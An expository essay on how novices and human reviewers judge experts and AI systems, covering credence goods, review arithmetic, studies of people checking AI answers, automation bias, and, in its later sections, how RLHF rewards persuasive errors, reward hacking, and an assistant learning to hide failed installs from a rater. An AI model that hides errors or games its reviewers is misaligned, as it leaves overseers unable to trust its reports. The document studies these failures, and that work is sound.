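Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice who can't judge an expert's current answers may still be able to judge past ones, because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can check it) at one time and exoteric (anyone can check it) at another. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a householder who has no idea how to fix an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair.

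When there are many possible answers, luck is unlikely to explain a correct one. A doctor who repeatedly picks a medicine that works, out of tens of thousands, almost certainly knows something. Once a novice has verified a few experts in this way, she has some reason to trust the people they train and the colleagues they recommend. Track records can therefore support relying on credentials and counting experts' opinions. Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally check track records. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to research a witness's past predictions.

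### Does it take an expert to use the evidence?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that all five sources are relevant but argues that using them well takes the expertise the novice lacks. His main example is the dispute over climate change. A well-prepared industry spokesman may argue better than a climate scientist. Sceptics can dismiss the scientists' consensus as groupthink, and an outsider can't easily answer them. Scientists have to rely on one another, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they do so too much. Some sceptics also have impressive credentials, and one is a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. When asked about their funding, sceptics point to the scientists' grants.

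Levy concludes that people use such evidence to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust its professors, so a person who trusts the wrong institutions can check credentials carefully and still trust the wrong people.

Reminding people to look at the evidence may therefore change little, especially since they already seem to use much of it. In *Non experts*, Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) compare Goldman's list with Hugo Mercier's account of how people actually assess what others tell them. Both include past performance, majority opinion and incentives. But Mercier finds that people also check whether a message fits what they already believe, which counts against an expert who is right about something surprising.

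Grundmann, in a chapter also titled *Experts*, finds a similar circularity in relying on expert agreement, since a layperson must know who the experts are before she can count how many agree. He suggests starting from science as an institution. When it works properly, it admits people for their training and talent, and rewards them for criticising one another. In his view, laypeople should treat its members as experts until they learn that it has stopped working properly, as Soviet biology did under Lysenko. This is a sensible starting point, but Levy could fairly reply that it also relies on trust.

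Track records are the least vulnerable to the objection. Levy grants that they help in simple cases but points out that few cases are that simple. If a mechanic replaces your brake pads and the new ones work, you know that he can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Comparing notes with friends won't settle it, because they drive differently. A proper test would require assigning many drivers to mechanics at random. Success can be even harder to define in public policy. Deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count, yet experts still disagree about whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered mortality.

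He also argues that if a record could settle a dispute, people would already have used it and the dispute would be over. This explains well why records seldom help with long-running controversies, but the argument is much weaker for a newcomer whose record nobody has examined, such as a newly released AI system. The brake pads are the more serious problem. A layperson can judge a record without help when they can see the result and have a fair idea of what would have happened otherwise. A repaired air conditioner meets both conditions, but preventive maintenance usually fails the second.

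### Goods that buyers can't judge

Economists have studied the brake-pad problem since 1973, when Michael Darby and Edi Karni gave the name *credence goods* to goods and services whose quality buyers often can't judge even after using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's *The Economics of Credence Goods* contrasts these with clothes, which buyers can inspect in the shop, and wine, which they can judge once they drink it.

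*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways a dishonest seller can exploit this advantage. He can *undertreat* by providing too little to solve the problem, *overtreat* by providing more than the customer needs, or *overcharge* by billing for work he didn't do. The paper quotes the old advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot of the car. The part shows that the mechanic replaced something, and a customer who can recognise wear can also see whether it needed replacing.

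*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a field experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists in Switzerland. Fifty of them, or 28 percent, recommended treatment anyway, and they did so more often when the patient appeared to have low socioeconomic status. The researchers counted all 50 recommendations as fraudulent. Some may have been honest mistakes, but the patient would have had no way to tell the difference. The experiment worked only because the researchers knew beforehand that his teeth were fine.

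Liability, which obliges the seller to provide a service good enough to solve the problem, has the best support of the possible remedies. In a large laboratory market that Dulleck and colleagues ran, liability greatly improved the results, while letting buyers verify which service they had received made little difference. Competition lowered prices but didn't protect buyers from undertreatment. Without liability or verification, undertreatment rose from 53 to 73 percent when buyers could choose among sellers. Outside the laboratory, liability depends on someone being able to prove that the service failed. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that a patient may stay ill after the right treatment, and a car that breaks down a few weeks after a repair may have developed a new fault.

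Another remedy is to separate diagnosis from sale, so that whoever says what the customer needs earns nothing from providing it. Many countries do this by separating doctors from pharmacies. In a laboratory experiment by Greiner and colleagues, separation reduced overtreatment by 26 percent but increased undertreatment by 19 percent. Overall efficiency rose by about 5 percent, a gain that was not statistically significant.

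In theory, the option of a second opinion may not stop experts from exaggerating. In a model by Kai Sülzle and Achim Wambach, the market can settle into a state where customers expect every expert to exaggerate. They then see no point in asking another one, so every expert can exaggerate safely. The model also allows for more honest markets, in which some customers do get a second opinion. Much as in Goldman's calculation, a second opinion needs to come from someone who doesn't share the first expert's reasons for being wrong.

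### What changes when the expert is an AI

Much of what AI systems produce is a credence good. A program that runs but stores passwords insecurely is a kind of undertreatment, and a needless rewrite of working code is a kind of overtreatment. Levy remarks that he has little hope of understanding how a large language model works, but can easily see when ChatGPT breaks down because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. Those signs are absent when an answer is fluent but wrong.

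All five of Goldman's sources have a counterpart for AI, though each has its own weakness.

| Source of evidence | What an overseer can look at | Main weakness with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | How well the system answers objections | Training can reward sounding convincing |
| Agreement | Whether other systems give the same answer | Copies repeat the same mistakes |
| Meta-experts | Benchmark scores, audits and specialists' reviews | The appraisers may know less than the system does |
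| Interests and biases | Who built the system and what its training rewarded | Outsiders often can't see the details of training |
| Track record | Past answers that people have since been able to check | The record may not carry over to tasks nobody can check |

Indirect argumentative justification works to the extent that people can't argue well about a subject without knowing it. Someone who can answer every objection about a cancer drug has usually spent years studying cancer. Coaching a witness weakens the connection between arguing well and knowing the subject, and RLHF may weaken it much further if raters reward confident answers to objections whether or not the answers are correct. In that case, an overseer should treat a model's fluent defence as weaker evidence of knowledge than a human specialist's.

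Asking the same model a question a hundred times can expose its random errors, but not a misconception that all hundred copies share. With a shared misconception, the other copies would agree with the first about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so the last fraction in Goldman's formula would be close to 1. Agreement between models from different developers is better evidence only to the extent that their errors differ. Copies do have one advantage over human experts, which is that an overseer can question each one separately and be certain that none has heard the others' answers. If their answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

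The economists' remedies face the same difficulty. A developer can separate diagnosis from treatment by having one model review another's code, without rewarding the reviewer for approving it. But if the two are copies of the same model, the reviewer may still miss the writer's mistakes. Making the developer liable for failures gives it a reason to look for them, but only if a customer could later notice and prove the failure.

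The main advantage of judging an AI rather than a human expert is that its track record is easier to measure. A developer can give a model 10,000 test questions in an afternoon, which no juror could do with a witness. If the model answers 98 percent correctly, its accuracy on questions of that type is known to within about 0.3 percentage points. But these questions have known answers, and the overseer may need to know something else, such as whether a treatment plan has overlooked a better option. The model's accuracy there might be 98 percent or 60 percent, and another 10,000 questions of the first type would hardly narrow the range. If Wei is right that AI improves fastest on tasks that are easy to check, the lower figure is a real possibility.

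The track record may also belong to a different system. Grundmann notes that credentials mainly reflect past competence, citing Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. AI models change faster than people. Goldman's inference from a proven expert to her students depends on her teaching them the methods that made her successful, but a developer may change its training methods between versions. Testing the new version on old questions doesn't fully solve this, because the answers may have been in its training data, as happened with some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

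An overseer can partly test whether a record carries over. She can ask questions that she can't check but someone else can, as in sandwiching, or questions whose answers will become known later. The ministers could ask an AI for pension forecasts one, three and five years ahead, and wait to see how quickly its accuracy falls. If the forecasts turn out badly, the ministers would know not to rely on longer ones, even without understanding the forecasting model. They would still have to extrapolate from five years to thirty if the results were good.

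## How well people check systems that know more than they do

An overseer still has to accept or reject individual answers from an AI, whatever she concludes about its general reliability. Regulators often treat this review as a safeguard. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk systems. But *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that overseers can miss errors, introduce new ones, or give everyone the illusion of control. An overseer's review is useful only if it leads to better results than accepting every answer would.

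### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a model answers two-option questions and is right with probability *a*. A reviewer looks at each answer and either keeps it or switches to the other option. She overturns wrong answers at rate *h* and right answers at rate *f*, so her false positive rate is 1 − *h*. The final answer is right if she keeps a right answer or overturns a wrong one:

$$\text{accuracy after review} = a(1-f) + (1-a)h$$

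Review helps only if this is greater than *a*, which simplifies to

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the model gives for each wrong one. It is 3 for a model that is 75 percent accurate, 19 at 95 percent and 99 at 99 percent. As the model improves, the reviewer has more right answers to spoil for each wrong one she could fix. If she overturns right and wrong answers at the same rate, she lowers the accuracy of any model that beats chance, and if she never overturns an answer, the accuracy stays the same.

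With more than two options, she can reject a wrong answer and then pick another wrong one. The formula still works if *h* counts only the wrong answers she replaces with the right one.

### Laypeople questioning a chatbot

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language that few people know. Participants first answered alone. They then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, typically spending about seven minutes on a question, and gave a final answer. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

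Participants were right 55 percent of the time alone and 71 percent after talking to the model. If they had copied its direct answers, they would have scored 75 percent. The shortfall is small but statistically significant.

Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, so *h* was about 0.375. Their overall accuracy of 71 percent implies that they also overturned about 18 percent of the model's right answers, so *f* was about 0.18. The ratio of *h* to *f* was therefore about 2, when they needed 3. Their questioning helped, since someone who ignored the model and was right 55 percent of the time would have a ratio of only about 1.2.

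The table applies the same two rates to models of different accuracy.

| Model's accuracy alone | Ratio of *h* to *f* needed | Accuracy after review by these participants |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 64% |
| 75% | 3 | 71% |
| 95% | 19 | 80% |
| 99% | 99 | 82% |

Of 1,000 answers from the 95 percent model, these reviewers would fix 19 of the 50 wrong ones and spoil 171 of the 950 right ones. Real reviewers would probably trust a better model more and overturn its answers less often. But if they still caught 37.5 percent of its mistakes, overturning more than about 2 percent of its right answers would make the results less accurate than the model alone. The mistakes of a better model may also be harder to spot, which would lower *h*.

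The figure of 72 overstates how well people caught errors. In 20 of those cases, GPT-3.5 had given the wrong answer when the researchers prepared the test but gave the right one during the conversation, so the participant only had to believe it. Another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, a broken rule or no useful information. In the remaining 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies to different questions, or both. Counting only those 40 would reduce *h* to about 0.21. The model may also have changed its answer in some of the cases where people overturned a right answer, so *f* could be too high as well, and the true ratio is uncertain.

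Looking for contradictions works only on models that contradict themselves. Recchia and colleagues warn that it would probably fail against a skilled deceiver or a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent with one another.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before starting the conversation, which is a very short form of debate. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, but not significantly better overall. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning strategies made no detectable difference.

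### Looking things up

People can do only weak checking in seven minutes with a chatbot and no other sources. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 was again right 75 percent of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help check its answer.

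Participants without the list were right 74 percent of the time, and those with it 73 percent. Specialists thought only about 40 percent of the suggested lines of research were likely to help. A separate group of ten people, who searched the web without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73 percent. Two of them scored about 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, but two others did very badly.

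Doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even in the later part of the study, when they earned an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. For example, a wrong answer to a legal question may state three rules correctly but misapply the third. Someone who looks up all three rules will find that the AI stated each correctly, and may become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

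Overseers might do better if they research a question before seeing the AI's answer, because agreement is stronger evidence when the two answers are independent, as in Goldman's calculation. Suppose the overseer is right 73 percent of the time, the AI is right 75 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree on about 62 percent of questions and be right on 89 percent of those. When they disagree, each is right about half the time, so the overseer knows which questions to send to a specialist.

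Even unlimited searching may not make up for missing expertise. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry designed to be hard to look up. People with or studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65 percent correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34 percent correctly, nine points above chance, after spending more than half an hour on each question with full access to the web. GPQA suited sandwiching experiments at the time because the best models scored between the two groups. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models now outscore doctorate-level experts on its hardest subset, so they no longer fall between the two groups there.

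### Why an earlier experiment looked better

The first sandwiching experiment, which Bowman and colleagues ran in 2022, had the opposite result. People with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. One group answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, which covers many academic and professional subjects. Another answered questions from the QuALITY benchmark, with five minutes for each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. All the questions had four options.

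| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, with the best prompting method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People using the model | 75% | 77% |
| Predicted score for answering what you know and copying the rest | 76% | 72% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90% | 94% |

These figures come from only four people per test. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group for doing too well unaided to count as a non-expert. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers can't do, but the participants' accuracy hardly improved during the test.

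The predicted scores in the table are calculated as follows. Someone who knows 43 percent of the exam answers and guesses the rest will score 57 percent, as the participants did alone. Instead of guessing, she could copy the model's answers without judging whether they are right. If the model is right on 57 percent of those questions, she will score 76 percent, almost exactly what people with the model scored.

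Recchia and colleagues found some support for this explanation in Bowman and colleagues' data. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly sent the model fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 compared with 5.6). The gap was wider in a replication (3.6 compared with 5.8). This pattern is consistent with people asking once and accepting the reply, but hard questions also lead to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues conclude only that some of the gain may come from people answering what they know and deferring to the model on the rest. The calculation also assumes that the model does as well on questions the person can't answer as on the others, which is probably too generous.

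The strategy doesn't fully explain the results for the stories, where participants beat the prediction by about five points. Several participants checked the model's answer by asking it for a supporting quotation or searching the story for a distinctive phrase it had used. As with a certificate, they could confirm the evidence without reading the whole story.

Answering the questions you know yourself helps only while you know things the model doesn't. If the model learns those answers too, your best strategy is to copy all its answers, and you add nothing. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2024 review of 106 experiments on people working with AI, as Recchia and colleagues recount. The combination tended to outperform both the person and the AI when the person was better at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. On average, the combination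 did worse than the better of the two, with losses in decision-making tasks and gains in creating content. The experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, did not show that average loss.

### Specialists as reviewers

Specialists may catch more errors than laypeople and spoil fewer right answers, but early evidence suggests that they can still do worse with a system's help than the system does alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that the median score was 74 percent for physicians with conventional resources and 76 percent for those who also had GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

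*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) makes it possible to estimate *h* and *f* for specialists. In the study, 46 physicians who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After giving a first answer, they saw an AI's answer and the passages it cited from textbooks and guidelines. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, then decided whether to change their own.

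The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, and only one did worse. But the study's counts imply that the AI's answers were right in 87.5 percent of these decisions. When the AI was wrong, the physicians ended up with the right answer 34 percent of the time. When it was right, they ended up with a wrong one 10 percent of the time. The ratio of these rates is 3.2, better than the laypeople's 2, but the physicians needed a ratio of 7 to match the AI's accuracy.

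The physicians avoided the AI's mistakes only when they already knew the answer. In 48 decisions, they started out right while the AI was wrong, and they kept their answer in 31. In another 44, the physicians' first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong, and no physician went on to find the right one. The cited passages apparently never helped them notice the mistake. This supports the argument in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) that a second reader improves safety only if the clinician and the model fail on different cases.

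The physicians were more likely to accept the AI's answer when they thought a citation supported it, whether or not the answer was right. When the AI was right and the physician wrong, physicians switched to its answer 77 percent of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34 percent if they didn't. When the AI was wrong and the physician right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The numbers are small, and the study didn't vary the citations experimentally. Still, this is a problem for the idea that an AI can make its answers checkable by attaching sources, because a passage may be about the right disease and drug without establishing that the answer is correct.

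The AI in this study used Llama-4 Scout, an open model that is far from the frontier but could run on a clinic's own computers. With GPT-5 instead, the same system answered 93 percent of a larger set of questions correctly. The physicians would need a ratio of 13 to improve on that.

Other recent studies show that AI helps professionals, but they don't show that professionals improve on the AI. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote plans that followed 50.5 percent of the relevant guidelines before they read an AI's advice and 70 percent afterward. On specialist cases, their score rose from 30 to 60 percent. They left their plans unchanged 7.5 percent of the time on those cases, compared with 22 percent in familiar primary care, so the advice influenced them most where they were least able to judge it.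 In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant raised legal reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by at least a quarter on most requirements.

To judge whether human oversight helps, we need to compare people working with an AI to the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial, also from 2026, that made this comparison. Clinicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but clinicians working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

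Reviewers can also notice an error and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to check ratings of educational videos by an AI running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The reviewers caught 44 percent of these planted errors and objected to about 10 percent of the sound scores. Because they objected to errors about 4.4 times as often as to sound scores, acting on their objections would improve a judge that was right up to about 81 percent of the time. But they rarely revised their own ratings. The planted errors were also easier to catch than many real ones, because the researchers kept only those that someone could confirm by watching the video.

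### Deferring to the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and pay too little attention to evidence against it. It can make a reviewer perform worse than she would without the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this among medical experts who estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI only 67 times. Of those switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 introduced one, so the experts would have done slightly better on those cases if they had ignored the advice.

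Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. No patient's care depended on the readings, and real systems make far fewer mistakes, so the experiment shows that bad advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does in practice.

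An AI can also mislead a reviewer by leaving something out. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening specialists read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI failed to flag was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. An AI's list of possible problems with a treatment plan could likewise lead a reviewer to check only those problems and miss others.

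Warning people doesn't reliably protect them. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into some of ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70 percent of each group consulted it, and the group assigned the errors reasoned significantly less well. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

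Some of this deference also occurs with human advisers. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Deferring to someone who usually knows better is often sensible, as Hardwig argued, but a reviewer's job is to find the cases where it isn't.

### Too many answers and too few errors

In experiments, reviewers check a handful of answers, and the AI may get a quarter or a third of them wrong. Someone checking a good system at work will see far more answers, and a much smaller share of them will be wrong. If each check takes 20 minutes, as in Recchia and colleagues' second study, a reviewer of a 75 percent accurate model finds an error every hour and 20 minutes on average, even if she misses none. With a 99 percent accurate model, she would see one every 33 hours, or about once in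 a working week. She would get almost no practice at recognising errors and would have good reason to expect the next answer to be correct.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so checking a very accurate system can cost more than checking a mediocre one. It also cites an analysis in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI improves. Even a perfectly motivated reviewer has limited time. If AI tools triple the number of applications an agency receives, and better screening halves the share of harmful ones it wrongly approves, the agency will still approve 50% more harmful applications than before.

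Looking at cases one at a time can also hide a pattern that would be obvious in the totals. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians had been responding to those alerts every day, but a nurse can't tell from one false alarm how often the alerts are wrong.

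### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers stay useful only if they remain good at the task, and using AI may erode that ability. The main direct evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland, where nineteen experienced doctors began using an AI that highlights possible polyps. Before then, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. In the three months after, that rate fell to 22.4 percent in colonoscopies they did without the AI. This was the only study of its kind that Sánchez's search identified.

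The fall may have other causes, because the researchers compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use the AI. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the detection rate in procedures that used the AI was 25.3 percent, also lower than the doctors' rate before they had it. Perhaps the AI only partly made up for a loss of skill, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

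Earlier trials had found that doctors detected more adenomas with AI than without it. Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, suggested that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit, because regular use of AI may already have weakened the skills of the doctors in the unaided groups. The same problem could affect any study that compares an AI with people who use AI every day.

### Making review worth doing

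Review can still help if people concentrate on the answers the model is most likely to get wrong. Suppose a 95 percent accurate model can flag a tenth of its answers as doubtful, and is right on only 60 percent of those. The ratio needed for the doubtful answers is 1.5, which even Recchia and colleagues' participants achieved. Reviewing only those answers would raise overall accuracy from 95 to about 95.4 percent, whereas reviewing everything would lower it to 80 percent. The gain is small, and it depends on the model flagging the answers that are likely to be wrong, because reviewers would never see the errors it makes with full confidence.

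The costs of different mistakes matter too. If rejecting an answer only means that a specialist looks at it next, then overturning a right answer wastes some time, while accepting a wrong one might injure a patient. When a wrong acceptance costs *C* times as much as a wrong rejection, review is worthwhile if

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{a}{(1-a)\,C}$$

When a model is 95 percent accurate and *C* is 20, the ratio needed falls from 19 to 0.95, so almost any reviewer who does better than chance is worth having. This is a good reason to keep people involved in high-stakes decisions even when they would lower average accuracy. But it only works if a better source can handle the rejected answers, and there may not be one when the model outperforms every available specialist.

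A person and an AI can work well together on a narrower task such as breast screening. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard two readings, with 44 percent less reading work. Sánchez suggests that this kind of help works because the AI points to a particular spot, which a radiologist can inspect quickly. Checking a fluent diagnosis, by contrast, takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez's explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly, and the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone.

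To test whether an organisation's reviewers help, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes planting known faults among the AI's outputs and recording how many the reviewers catch. A reviewer who never overrides a system known to make errors isn't really reviewing it. The paper also recommends that reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's, have enough time for each decision, and regularly practise without AI.

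Planted faults would give a direct estimate of *h*, and a sample of outputs known to be correct would give *f*. Planting faults also makes errors more common, which may help reviewers stay alert. But people can plant only the kinds of faults they have thought of.

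## How training turns reviewers' mistakes into persuasive errors

Training a model on reviewers' approval can produce faults that nobody would have thought to plant. When a reviewer checks finished work once, her mistakes don't affect what the model writes next. But if developers train the model on her verdicts, the kinds of wrong answers she passes become more common and the kinds she catches become rarer. After many rounds, the wrong answers that remain are mostly the kinds she can't catch.

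Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and reviewers approve 90 percent of its correct answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones. They then approve 54 + 20 = 74 percent of all its answers. Suppose also that half of the wrong answers are blunders, which reviewers approve 20 percent of the time, and half are plausible errors, which they approve 80 percent of the time. Training on the reviewers' approval makes the blunders rarer. If plausible errors replace all of them and the model gets no better at the task, approval rises to 54 + 32 = 86 percent while accuracy stays at 60 percent.

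| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong answers that reviewers pass | 50% | 80% |
| Answers that reviewers approve | 74% | 86% |
| Approved answers that are wrong | 27% | 37% |

The reviewers are as careful as before, but their false positive rate has risen because they now face errors that are harder to spot. A developer who assumed the rate was still 50 percent would conclude from the 86 percent approval that the model was now right 90 percent of the time.

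Correct answers still score highest in this example, so training pushes the model towards them when it can produce them. Training rewards persuasive errors on questions the model can't answer, or where sounding right is much easier to learn than being right. Much of the disagreement about experiments in this area is over whether the models had a fair chance of answering correctly.

### Three rewards

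*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The *true reward* ($R^*$) is what the developer wants, such as a program being correct. Establishing it often takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training. The *human reward* ($R^{\text{human}}$) is the verdict of a person with limited time. The *trained reward* ($R^{\text{train}}$) is the automatic score that training optimises, usually produced by a reward model fitted to human verdicts.

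Errors can make the human reward differ from the true reward, and the trained reward differ from the human one. In *reward hacking*, a model exploits these errors to raise its trained reward. Some hacks exploit only the automatic score, and people notice them easily. In one well-known case, a system meant to win a boat race went in circles, hitting the same targets for points. In another, a model trained on an automatic measure of summary quality wrote summaries that people could barely read.

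Reward models make subtler mistakes of this kind. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of reward models and people on pairs of answers that differed in a surface feature such as flattery or vagueness. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of comparisons. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to favour features that people slightly disliked. A developer can find these mistakes by asking people to check the answers the reward model prefers.

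That check fails when the raters themselves are wrong, because a developer who reads a few examples may make the same mistake. Fooling people is harder for a model to learn than fooling the reward model, because only the reward model's scores affect its training. But the reward model learns from people's judgments, so a trick that fools one may well fool the other.

### Errors that average out and errors that a model learns

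Random rating mistakes don't do this kind of damage. Suppose 90 percent of attentive raters would choose the better of two replies, but a fifth of all clicks are random. The better reply then wins 82 percent of comparisons instead of 90. The reward model learns a smaller difference between the two scores but still scores the better reply higher, and more comparisons make that ranking more certain.

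If a shared misconception leads 60 percent of raters to choose the worse reply, more comparisons only make it more certain that the reward model will prefer that reply too. By contrast, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that enough comparisons will reveal what a rater values if she reasons perfectly and what she sees is noisy but otherwise complete.

Real ratings contain both kinds of error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that the raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had only added noise, removing them should have changed the averages much less. But harm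 ratings have no answer key, so the result can't show which set of verdicts was better.

People also fail to notice when a recorded preference isn't theirs. In an experiment described in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), researchers secretly swapped some of the participants' choices between texts, and the participants missed 91 percent of the swaps. Wu also tested how bad labels affect *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With half the labels corrupted, the selected answers were no better than ones picked at random, as expected, since labels that are wrong half the time give no information about which of two answers is better. But the reward model's scores for the selected answers kept rising as it chose from more candidates, so a developer watching only the scores would have thought the answers were steadily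 improving.

### When the rater sees only part of the work

A rater who reasons well can still make systematic mistakes, because she may not see everything the AI did. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant installs graphics drivers, then may try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. It can switch off error messages, so a failed attempt leaves no trace in the log.

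Suppose the drivers alone are worth 1 to the user, and the drivers plus CUDA are worth 11. An attempt at CUDA succeeds half the time. If it fails, the total is −4, or −5 if the assistant hides the failure. When the log shows only the drivers, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there (worth 1) and that it hid a failure (worth −5), so she values the outcome at the average, −2.

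| What the assistant does | Average value as the rater sees it | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | −2 | 1 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 4.5 | 3 |

Hiding errors looks best to the rater because a success still scores 11, while a failure leaves the ambiguous log, which scores −2, instead of an admitted failure, which scores −4. RLHF trains the assistant to do what looks best to the rater, so it learns to hide errors, even though logging them is worth more. The rater in this example is already suspicious, but she would have to be more than 83 percent sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure before honest logging looked better.

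Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy (a way of behaving) shows deceptive inflation relative to another if it looks better to the rater and increases the average amount by which she overestimates results. Here that amount rises from 0 to 1.5. The definition doesn't require the assistant to intend to deceive anyone.

More suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA would install successfully only 10 percent of the time, and the rater is 90 percent sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best choice is to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the rater values that at −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging any failure is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. Training favours trying CUDA because the log shows the rater that no failure was hidden. This is *overjustification*, in which the assistant adopts a worse policy because it reduces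 how much the rater underestimates the results.

The paper's main theorem shows that these are the only two ways to go wrong in this setting. Suppose RLHF considers a policy optimal when it isn't, and would reject another policy that truly is. If what happened fully determines what the rater sees, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater who is rational apart from her limited view. It doesn't estimate how often real training goes wrong.

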